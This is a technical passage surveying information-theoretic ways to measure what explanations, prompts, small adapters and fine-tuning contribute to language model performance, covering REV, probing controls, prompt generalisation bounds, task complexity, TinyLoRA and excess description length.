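A written explanation can make an answer easy to predict just by repeating it. "Mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator because the refrigerator is where they stay fresh" reveals the answer but explains nothing. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) tried to measure only what an explanation adds to such a restatement. They used a conditional form of V-information from *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures what one input adds for a given reader who already has another.

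For a question x, an answer y and an explanation r, they first build an empty explanation b, which only combines the question and the answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two copies of a language model, T5 Large, to predict the answer. One copy, g′, sees only b, and the other, g, sees both r and b. The score is

REV(x, y, r) = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y).

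This is the number of bits (or nats, if the logarithm is natural) that r saves a reader who already has b. A score near zero means the explanation adds almost nothing, and a negative score means it points away from the answer.

On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with carefully written explanations, the human explanations averaged 0.79. On e-SNLI, where many explanations only say that one sentence implies another, they averaged 0.08. In a separate set of 250 explanations by GPT-3, REV matched human judgments of whether an explanation supported its answer 80% of the time, compared with 35% and 23% for two older measures based on accuracy.

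In this formula, however, the statement b already contains the answer. If g′ copied the answer from b, its code length would be zero, and no explanation could score above zero. A positive score thus depends on g′ failing to fully extract the answer from b. On QuaRTz, whose questions have two options, human explanations averaged 1.39. Guessing between the options at random gives a code length of only 1 bit, so g′ must on average have done worse than random guessing, perhaps because it wasn't restricted to the two options. The scores may still rank explanations sensibly, but they don't measure how many bits an explanation contributes. *RORA* (2024) drops this baseline and instead tries to make the evaluator ignore the parts of an explanation that give the answer away.

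A good score also doesn't mean the answer is right. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, an older Google model, wrote before answering common-sense questions. The average scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 got 77% of the questions right and LaMDA 59%. Both models mostly wrote reasoning that supported whatever answer they then gave. Similarly, when the target is the model's own output, a high prompt value doesn't mean the output is correct.

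### Probes on reasoning models

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied Hewitt and Liang's random tags almost unchanged, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a check on whether a probe reflects the model. They also use description-length probes to judge explanations of how models use their context, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

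Newer studies have adapted the controls to models that reason in writing. Success is more common at some positions in the reasoning than at others, so a probe might seem to tell successful reasoning from failed reasoning when it has only detected the position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) rules this out by training control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

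A probe that appears to find a model's final answer before the model has finished reasoning may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined 353 cases in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before naming the right one. From the model's state just before the wrong name, one probe predicted that name 96.6% of the time (guessing would give 23.4%). A second probe of the same design, trained to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time (guessing would give 18.6%). The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 39.3% of the time four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before.

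Han and colleagues checked that the second probe wasn't too weak by planting an artificial signal for the final answer in the states, which the probe detected at a tenth of full strength. But the result didn't hold in a different test, where Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions and a probe predicted the final answer far better than it predicted the next candidate. The two tests used different models, tasks, positions and probes, so nobody knows which of these differences reversed the result.

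Titov and Pimentel, whose 2020 papers took different views of probing, both worked with Vergara-Browne. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that representations keep all the information in the input, and they say description-length probing measures how easy that information is to extract. Their own measure, task complexity, counts the length of everything needed to make a model perform a task.

### One answer instead of many labels

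These methods work because a probe makes thousands of predictions. A prompt written for a single proof yields only one, so most of the controls stop working.

The prequential code separates learning from memorising by testing the probe on each new block of labels before training on it. With only one label, the total code length is just the length needed to encode that label before any learning, and there are no later labels to test whether the probe has learned anything. Zhong and colleagues could test a prompt on hundreds of facts that were not used to train it. A hint about one theorem has no unseen cases to test it on, so a hint that contains the answer can produce exactly the same result as one that elicits knowledge the model already has.

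A probe also starts with random weights, so everything it learns about the task comes from labels that the researcher can count. The person who writes a hint may draw on decades of study. The hint's length limits how much of that knowledge it can pass on, but we have no comparable record of what went into choosing it.

Something like a control task is still possible for short answers. An evaluator could have the same person write an equally long hint for a plausible wrong answer. Suppose the true hint raises the probability of the right answer from one in 1,000 to one half, a gain of about 9 bits. If the false hint does the same for the wrong answer, the true hint's effect is no evidence that the model had any information about the answer. If the false hint has much less effect, the model probably contributed some information. Schwarzschild and colleagues used this kind of control when they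 searched for prompts that would produce random strings as well as famous quotations.

This control is less useful for proofs. A model given a false hint can produce a proof that a sound checker accepts only if it ignores or corrects the hint. A false hint will therefore nearly always do worse than a true one, even if the true hint supplied every difficult step.

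## How short a program can fit a model to a whole task

A prompt written for a whole task has to work on every question in it, unlike a hint about one theorem. We can therefore compare the prompt's length with all the answers together, even when each answer is too short to compare with a prompt. For example, the answers to 1,000 four-option questions take 2,000 bits.

Suppose a 200-token prompt greatly improves a model's score on these questions. Whether the prompt could contain the answers depends on how much information each token carries. At the flat rate of 16.6 bits per token, the prompt can hold 3,320 bits, enough for the whole answer key and some instructions for reading it. If the prompt is ordinary prose, at about 3 bits per token, it holds about 600 bits, less than a third of the key.

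Even 600 bits could help a lot. A prompt that listed 300 answers and left the model to guess the other 700 would score 47.5% on average. A better scheme would fix 2⁶⁰⁰ random answer sheets before anyone sees the key, then use the prompt to give the number of the best sheet, which would have about 68% of the answers right. No real model could use such a scheme, but it limits what the counting argument can show. With a 600-bit prompt, a score of 65% therefore doesn't prove that the model knew anything. Reaching 90% this way would take about 1,370 bits, so some of that score must come from the model.

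Real prompts probably store much less. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that, for prompts made of trained vectors, the number of question-and-answer pairs a prompt can reliably store grows at most linearly with the prompt's length.

### How far a prompt can overfit

An answer key is useless on new questions, so the obvious test is to try the prompt on some. Learning theory also gives a guarantee that needs no new questions, provided the prompt is short. Before looking at the questions, choose a prefix-free code for prompts, which is a code where no codeword is the beginning of another. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every prompt satisfies

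true error ≤ error on the sample + √[ (b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n ],

where b is the prompt's length in bits under that code and n is the number of questions in the sample, which must be independent draws from the task.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a single prompt chosen in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its sample error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Searching through many prompts raises the chance that at least one has such a gap, so we divide the total risk d among them, giving each b-bit prompt a share of d × 2⁻ᵇ. In a prefix-free code, the values of 2⁻ᵇ add up to at most one, so the shares add up to at most d. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to d × 2⁻ᵇ and solving for ε gives the square root.

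With d = 0.05, the margins in percentage points are:

| Prompt length | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 19 | 6 | 2 |
| 600 bits | 46 | 14 | 5 |
| 3,320 bits | 107 | 34 | 11 |

For the prompt long enough to hold the whole answer key to 1,000 questions, the margin is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The margin doesn't depend on how someone found the prompt, so the guarantee still holds if they tried a million prompts on the sample and kept the best.

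But a prompt that generalises may still have supplied the answers, as AutoPrompt's "bishop" prompt did. The bound excludes an answer key but not a short rule that the model didn't know.

### Guarantees for real prompts

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023), Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues calculated such bounds for image classifiers built with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. To build a classifier, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "This is a dog", and assigns each image to the class whose caption fits best. The researchers simulated aggressive prompt engineering with a greedy search that extended the captions one token at a time, each time adding the token that most improved accuracy on the training images.

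Akinwande and colleagues measured the captions' lengths in two ways. One counted a flat rate of about 15.6 bits per CLIP token, and the other used the probabilities of the language model LLaMA-7B. The last two columns give the resulting upper limits on the true error. People wrote the ImageNet captions, and the search found the others.

| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Limit, flat rate | Limit, language model |
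|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

These limits are tight by the standards of the field. For ordinary neural networks trained on ImageNet, the best earlier limit in the comparison was 93.0%, or 40.9% if researchers used some of the data to choose the code.

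They also replaced some of the training labels with random ones, a control much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Ordinary networks can memorise random labels, but with prompts, accuracy fell on the training and test images together, so the search couldn't find captions that fitted the random labels.

A loose limit is not evidence of overfitting, though. With only 20 images per class from CIFAR-10, the prompts had a test error of 13.8% and a limit of 63.4%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's representations of the same images had a test error of only 3.8%, but its limit was above 100%.

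All of these limits assume that CLIP had not trained on the images in the sample. Akinwande and colleagues couldn't check this, since CLIP's training data is not public. The bound also doesn't explain why a few words are enough to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers attribute that to what CLIP had learned, which would count as part of the model's contribution to the answer.

The choice of code matters more when there are few examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, optimised prompts for detecting hate speech with only 150 to 300 examples. Before measuring a prompt's length, they gave the language model that supplied the code a sentence about the task. This reduced the measured length of the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 57 bits to 39. The reduction is legitimate because the sentence names the task without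 revealing any labels.

When their search minimised the bound, it found "Is this hate speech?", which takes 25 bits. When it maximised accuracy alone, it found a 120-bit prompt that listed characteristics such as race and religion. The longer prompt made fewer errors on the training examples (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on the test examples (14.1% against 11.2%). This pattern suggests overfitting, although the differences in test error could be due to chance. Even for the short prompt, the limit on the true error was 46.8%, too high to be useful in practice.

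The guarantee also covers only new questions from the same source. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that grow as they accumulate narrow instructions for particular examples. Such a prompt may do well on new questions of the same kind but fail on harder versions or a related task.

### Task complexity

People can fit a model to a task by prompting it, training it on examples or adding new weights to it. It isn't obvious how to compare a 200-token prompt with 1,000 training examples or a million weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare them by treating each as part of a program and counting its bits.

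They wanted to settle a dispute about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues had turned a pre-trained model into a good assistant by training it on 1,000 examples. Other supporters pointed out how few weights need to change, or how much a careful prompt can do. Critics replied that on many tasks a few examples leave a model far below its best performance. Neither side had defined "knowledge" or "abilities" precisely enough for the evidence to settle the dispute.

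In the definition that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose, a task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches this score on average:

C(T_δ) = min { length of P : P scores at least δ on T }.

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the same minimum when the program can also read θ, the weights of a given model. The difference,

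C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the information that the model contains about the task. It corresponds to Kolmogorov's K(y) − K(y|p), with a model in place of the prompt and a whole task in place of the single string.

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) is at most b, which means that some program of b bits or fewer gets the model to score δ. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

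In the experiments, each program is a Python script with a file of data, and both count towards its length. What the file contains depends on the method:

- For a prompt, it contains the text of the prompt, which the model itself compresses by arithmetic coding.
- For training, it contains compressed examples. The program decodes one batch, trains the model on it and then decodes the next, much as in Voita and Titov's prequential code.
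- For an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, it contains those weights at 16 bits each. One variant of the method learns to use fewer bits where it can.

### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the pre-trained versions of three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. The tasks were word problems from GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, a set of requests with rules that a program can check, such as "do not use commas".

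Without any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the word problems. A program of only 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. A program about 280 times as long, at 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%, and still longer programs hardly improved on that. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. To reach their best scores on following instructions, the models needed programs of slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

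Each trade-off curve shows the best score found at each program length. Mostly, prompts scored best at the shortest lengths, training on a subset of the examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

If the 4,358-bit program for mathematics is a prompt, as the shortest programs mostly were, 3,704 of its bits (463 characters) are the Python script that runs the prompt, and only about 650 are the prompt itself. The translation prompt would take about 290 bits. Neither prompt could hold more than a small part of the answers to its test, so most of the ability must have come from the model.

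Using a common unit also changes how to interpret some earlier results. One method for storing a fine-tuned model records about one bit of change per weight, which its inventors took as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, this comes to 3 billion bits, while all the GSM8K training examples take about 30 million. Sending the examples and repeating the training would take far fewer bits.

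Another group had argued that mathematical reasoning is not superficial, because retraining only a model's output layer doesn't produce it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that, for Olmo3 7B, this method gives long programs that perform poorly, so its failure doesn't rule out a short program of a different kind.

### Before and after post-training

The researchers repeated the measurements at different stages of training. With random weights, no program they tried got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best program reached 67.6% but needed about 5 million bits. The best score on IFEval needed 25 million.

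Post-training, the later stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, raised the best scores further. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Post-training also made long programs almost unnecessary, since lengthening a program beyond 10,000 bits made very little difference for the post-trained models.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pre-training easier to access. But the post-training data for both models included material from the GSM8K training set and instructions like those in IFEval, which they acknowledge may explain part of the effect. SmolLM3's post-training used roughly 150 gigabytes of text, none of which counts towards the program's length, because the definition takes the finished model as given. Conditional complexity measures only what a user still has to add, so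 we can't use it to determine at which stage of training the model acquired the rest.

### How far to trust the lengths

Every measured length is an upper bound, and some of the bounds are clearly loose. The pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best score on GSM8K only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. A program that long could contain a different model and ignore the one it was given. If the training is reproducible, a much shorter program could contain the 30 million bits of examples and recreate the same weights by training on them.

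Zip compression would also have shortened the stored weights by about a fifth, but the researchers left it out to save time. They tried to shorten the programs by combining a few training examples with a few trained weights, but this didn't help. The curves may already be close to the true minimum, or the combination may just have been a poor one.

The other half of the definition is even harder to measure. Showing that a model contains a lot of information about a task also requires knowing the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model, and nobody knows how to estimate that. Common sense suggests that the program would be very long for French translation. The program for proving theorems is tiny, because task complexity, like Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time and so allows exhaustive search. By this definition, even an excellent mathematical model contains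 almost no information about proving theorems.

The experiments also count all Python libraries as part of the machine, so library code doesn't add to a program's length. Someone could abuse this by putting a complete solution in a library and importing it with one line. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't, and the most specialised library they used compresses text with language models. Excluding library code makes little difference for a program of several megabytes, but a 4,358-bit program would be many times longer if it had to include the code that runs the model.

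The length also doesn't include the work of finding the program. An adapter for GSM8K counts only as its final weights, although its training used 395,000 examples. This is reasonable for judging where the answers came from, since a b-bit program can pass on at most b bits of what the search found. But to judge how easily a user could bring out an ability, we also need to know how much work the search took.

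Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose how short a program must be, or how well it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial, so they set no threshold and report the whole curve. This leaves the original dispute partly open, because people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether a megabyte is a lot.

### Thirteen trained numbers

The shortest adapters come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to 91% on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take 208 bits, about as many bits as 70 tokens of ordinary prose.

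The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, needs at least 3 million trained numbers for a model of about this size. The method of Morris and colleagues, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the few directions in which W already acts most strongly, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, so training can adjust as few as one number for the whole model.

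It is unclear whether the gain on GSM8K was 15 points or less than four. Morris and colleagues describe a rise from 76% to 91%, but their results table lists 88.2% for the untrained model and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on a harder set of problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while retraining every weight raised it to 55.2%. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the full gain, although the figures for the untrained and fully retrained models come from another group's paper.

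Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few numbers. It reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues offer an unproven explanation that fits the results, based on counting bits. A worked solution contains a lot of information, most of it about wording, and nothing marks which parts matter. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, the rewards in the GSM8K runs carried at most 90,000 bits, all of them about correctness.

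So few bits can't teach a model arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion from a different experiment. In all four pairs of models tested, an adapter learned from 100 problems to imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it matched that model's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. The adapter had less than 0.5% as many weights as the model, but that is still a lot of bits. For a model with 7 billion weights, even 0.27% is 19 million numbers, or about 300 million bits.

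Updates as small as TinyLoRA's are short enough for the overfitting bound to be useful. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with an ordinary LoRA adapter. They then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it and rounded each number in the update to one of five levels. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the bound guaranteed an accuracy on new problems 9 to 51 points above the original model's, and only 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. With an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same model, the bound guaranteed nothing. The size of the adapter trained first doesn't affect the TinyLoRA result, because the bound depends only on the length of the final update.

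How much training a handful of numbers helps depends heavily on the model. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tried TinyLoRA on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*. Reinforcement learning with four trained numbers raised the pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 6.9 points. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training four or fewer numbers never added more than 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

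With so few numbers, reinforcement learning isn't necessary. Kulkarni and colleagues also treated the model as a black box, using a method that picks values for the numbers, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next values. With four numbers, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 10.3 points. When they scored models on their single most probable answer, the method overtook reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempted solutions, averaged across the four model families. A typical reinforcement learning run used 101,000. Both methods produce programs of the same length, so task complexity doesn't reflect this fifty-fold difference in the number of attempts.

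Neither search found much in Llama, Mistral or DeepSeek. These models may lack the ability that a few numbers brought out in Qwen, or they may have it in a form that TinyLoRA's few random directions don't reach. Success with a longer adapter wouldn't tell us which is true, because a longer adapter also has more capacity to teach the model something new.

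## Bits learned in fine-tuning, and the line between eliciting and teaching

Counting the bits a model learns in fine-tuning is one proposed way to tell whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. An ability the model already has should need few bits, because training only has to point to it, while a missing ability should need many, because training has to supply it.

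Elizabeth Donoway, a physicist at Berkeley, and colleagues developed this claim in three papers. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* defines a measure in bits, and *Bits That Count* applies it to real models. They are mainly concerned with safety, because people with very little data could unlock a dangerous ability that takes only a few bits to bring out.

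A model's test score before training isn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it, because a model with a hidden ability can score the same as one without it. Suppose two models both score 20%, and the same short training raises one by 30 points and the other by 10. A forecast based only on the score must be the same for both, so it will be off by at least 10 points for one of them. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) proves the general version of this and proposes giving each model a small amount of training to see how it responds.

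### Training a few random weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one closes after training only a few randomly chosen weights. If the pre-trained model scores 20% and full fine-tuning brings it to 80%, a score of 50% closes half the gap.

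Training 10 to 100 weights closed as much as half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The pattern held across model families, model sizes, subjects and task formats, and it held for reasoning models too. Giving the models more computation when they answered didn't change it much.

The share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. One such curve, for n trained weights, is

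share closed = 1 / [1 + (n₀/n)ᵏ],

where n₀ is the number of weights that closes half the gap and k sets the steepness. Setting n₀ to 100 and k to 0.64 roughly reproduces the published figures. Training 10 weights then closes 19% of the gap, 100 weights 50%, 1,000 weights 81% and 10,000 weights 95%.

The S shape by itself is weak evidence of a hidden ability. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar threshold for an image classifier with 11 million weights, apparently trained from scratch. The midpoint was at about 6,000 trained dimensions on CIFAR-10 and at 10,752 on CIFAR-100. The small number of weights the language models needed is stronger evidence than the shape of their curve.

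The number of weights gives only an upper limit on the number of bits. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can hold 1,600 bits, but training uses far fewer if many different values work equally well, as they may. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, even at 8-bit precision. At that rate, 100 weights would hold 200 bits, though a rate measured for whole networks may not apply to a handful of weights.

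Choosing the weights at random also avoids undercounting the bits. If the researchers had searched for the best 100 weights in a model with 8 billion, identifying each one would take up to 33 bits, twice as many as storing its value. With a random choice, anyone can regenerate the list from the random seed.

### Excess description length

Instead of counting weights, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* measures how many bits the training labels take while the model is still learning. It uses prequential coding, as Voita and Titov did for probes. The excess description length (EDL) of a training run with n examples is

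EDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n × L,

where pᵢ₋₁ gives the model's probabilities after training on the first i − 1 examples, and L is the average number of bits that the finished model needs for the answer to a new question. Some invented figures for six examples:

| Example | Bits for its answer, before training on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.5 |
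| Total | 8.0 |

If the finished model needs 0.5 bits per new answer, six new answers take 3 bits, and EDL is 8 − 3 = 5 bits.

Only the first pass through the data counts towards the 8 bits, because after that the model has seen the labels. But training may continue for many more passes. If they bring L down to 0.3 bits, EDL rises to 6.2 bits without any new labels. If the model overfits instead and L rises to 1.5 bits, EDL falls to −1 bit.

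The paper proves that EDL can't be negative on average as long as no training step makes the model worse, on average, at new questions. Every question in the first pass is new to the model, so the expected loss on it equals the model's average loss on new questions at that point. Under this condition, that loss is never lower than the final loss.

Whitney and colleagues introduced an older measure, surplus description length, in 2021. It subtracts the lowest loss that any model of this type could reach. If that were 0.2 bits per example, the surplus for the invented run would be 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 bits. The lowest possible loss is usually unknown, whereas L is easy to measure. The abstract of the EDL paper says that the two measures converge with unlimited data, but the proof covers only the difference per example. If the final loss after n examples is 1/√n bits above the lowest one, the difference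 per example shrinks to zero while the total difference, √n bits, keeps growing.

EDL depends on how quickly the loss falls as well as how far. Suppose two models each start with a loss of 4 bits per answer and end at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. If the first model's loss falls to 0.5 after one example, its EDL is 3.5 bits. If the second improves steadily, its loss averages 1.75 bits above the final level, and its EDL is about 1,750 bits. The claim about eliciting and teaching is essentially that the loss falls quickly, as in the first model, when fine-tuning elicits a hidden ability, and gradually, as in the second, when it teaches a missing one.

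Both models improved by 3.5 bits per answer. EDL per example was 0.0035 bits for one model and 1.75 for the other. It is a lower bound on the improvement because it compares the finished model with the average model during training, which has already made part of the improvement. The paper incorrectly describes it as an upper bound. A low EDL is therefore hard to interpret without the scores from before and after training, and a model that learns nothing has an EDL of zero.

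### Random labels, single labels and answer formats

Random labels contain nothing to learn, so they should give an EDL of zero. With two equally likely labels, no model can average less than 1 bit per new label. If the model always predicts 50–50, 100 training labels take 100 bits and so do 100 new labels, so EDL is zero.

The paper claims that the average is zero however the model trains, but this fails if the model memorises. Suppose the first pass still takes 100 bits, but after many more passes the model is so confident in accidental patterns that it needs 3 bits per new label. EDL is then −200 bits. The proof relies on the theorem that EDL is never negative on average, but that theorem's condition doesn't hold when the model memorises.

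Random labels can also give a positive EDL. A model that initially gives one of the two labels a probability of 90% needs 1.74 bits per label on average. Learning to predict 50–50 reduces this to 1 bit. The model has learned how common each label is, even though it can't predict which question gets which label.

A single label can raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 100%. Suppose a model can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones but hasn't been trained on whether favourable ones are marked 0 or 1. The first label takes 1 bit to encode and settles this, so all later labels take 0 bits. EDL is therefore 1 bit no matter how many examples follow.

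On average, a yes-or-no label can provide at most one bit about which of many possible rules is correct, although the paper also claims that it can provide many. The average information a label provides about the rule can't exceed the learner's uncertainty about the label, which is at most log₂ k bits if there are k possible labels. The paper's formal result assumes both that only one of m rules fits the observed label and that every label fits m/k rules. These assumptions are compatible only if m equals k, in which case the log₂ k bits in the label are exactly the log₂ m bits needed to identify the rule.

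A particular label can carry more information than this average. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and 1,023 of them predict "no" for a certain question. A "yes" answer carries 10 bits, because it leaves only one rule. But the chance of a "yes" is 1 in 1,024, so the answer carries only about 0.01 bits on average. A teacher who knows the right rule can pick the question for which that rule alone predicts "yes". The extra information comes from the teacher's choice of question, much as an expert can help a model by choosing among its attempts.

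Models also have to learn how to present their answers, which can hide what happens to the ability itself. Suppose getting the format right requires 5 bits per answer at first, and this falls steadily to zero over 10 examples. The ability also requires 5 bits per answer at first, but takes 1,000 examples to learn. The table gives the EDL per example in bits.

| Training examples | From the format | From the ability | Total |
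|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who stopped at 100 examples would see a falling total and might conclude that training had quickly brought out a hidden ability, even though the model had learned only a tenth of it. To avoid this mistake, the paper recommends scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. The paper's formula for the early stage gives about 5 bits at 10 examples instead of 2.5, because it leaves out the fall in loss during the first pass.

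Averaging can also obscure an ability that matters on only a few questions. A rule that saves 10 bits on 1% of questions saves 0.1 bits per question on average. Training could therefore teach a model something important about a rare type of question and barely change its EDL per example.

### Rising and falling curves

*Bits That Count* distinguishes eliciting from teaching by how EDL changes with the size of the training set. If the model already has the ability, most of the learning should come from the first few examples, so EDL per example should fall as the training set grows. If the model lacks the ability, EDL per example should rise at first.

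The expected rise comes from a simple model of learning. Suppose a task consists of K = 1,000 separate facts that come up equally often. Each answer takes 10 bits until the model has seen that fact, and nothing afterwards. After n examples, the expected EDL is approximately

10 × [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)].

After fine-tuning on only a few examples, the model still can't answer most new questions, so the two parts of EDL nearly cancel. As the model learns more of the facts, the subtracted part shrinks. The last column of the table is for a model that already has all the information it needs except one 10-bit choice, which the first example settles.

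| Training examples | Facts seen | EDL per example, 1,000 facts | EDL per example, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.64 | 0.01 |
| 1,790 | 83% | 2.98 | 0.006 |
| 7,000 | 99.9% | 1.42 | 0.001 |

The formula in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* implies that total EDL stops accelerating at K examples and that EDL per example peaks at about 1.79K, when the model has yet to see a sixth of the facts. The paper's text instead places an accelerating phase near K ln K examples, about 6,900 here, when the model has seen almost all the facts. The peak in real data should therefore come much earlier than K ln K.

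*Bits That Count* reports experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. As expected, EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited an ability and rose at first when training taught one. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance, while teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero.

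These results would be circular if the curve were the only evidence that a model already had the ability. In the most convincing experiment, the researchers therefore first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on the target task. The curve changed from the teaching shape to the eliciting shape, and the task needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information than without that training.

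This is good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge. It doesn't show that the model needed fewer bits overall to learn the ability, since EDL on the target task doesn't count the bits learned in the earlier lesson. The evidence would be stronger if an equally long lesson in an unrelated skill left the curve unchanged, because any extra training might make a model adapt faster.

### How much an adapter can hold

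EDL also helps predict when a small adapter will do worse than full fine-tuning. When training taught an ability, LoRA adapters fell behind once EDL exceeded about 1 bit per trained parameter, but when it elicited one, the limit was only about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. For an adapter with 3 million parameters, these limits come to about 3 million bits for teaching and 30,000 to 300,000 for eliciting.

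It seems odd that an adapter reaches its limit a hundred times sooner when the model already has the ability. If each parameter can hold one bit of new information, lack of storage is unlikely to explain a limit of a hundredth of a bit per parameter. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* treats the reason for these limits as an open question.

One possible explanation is that a very small adapter can't make the right kind of change to the model, however little information the change requires. Suppose eliciting an ability has an EDL of 100 bits. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per number, an adapter would start to fall behind with fewer than 1,000 to 10,000 numbers. That range is similar to the number of random weights that closed 95% of the gap to full fine-tuning. The lower limit may therefore reflect a minimum adapter size rather than a limit on information.

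### Cases that don't fit the pattern

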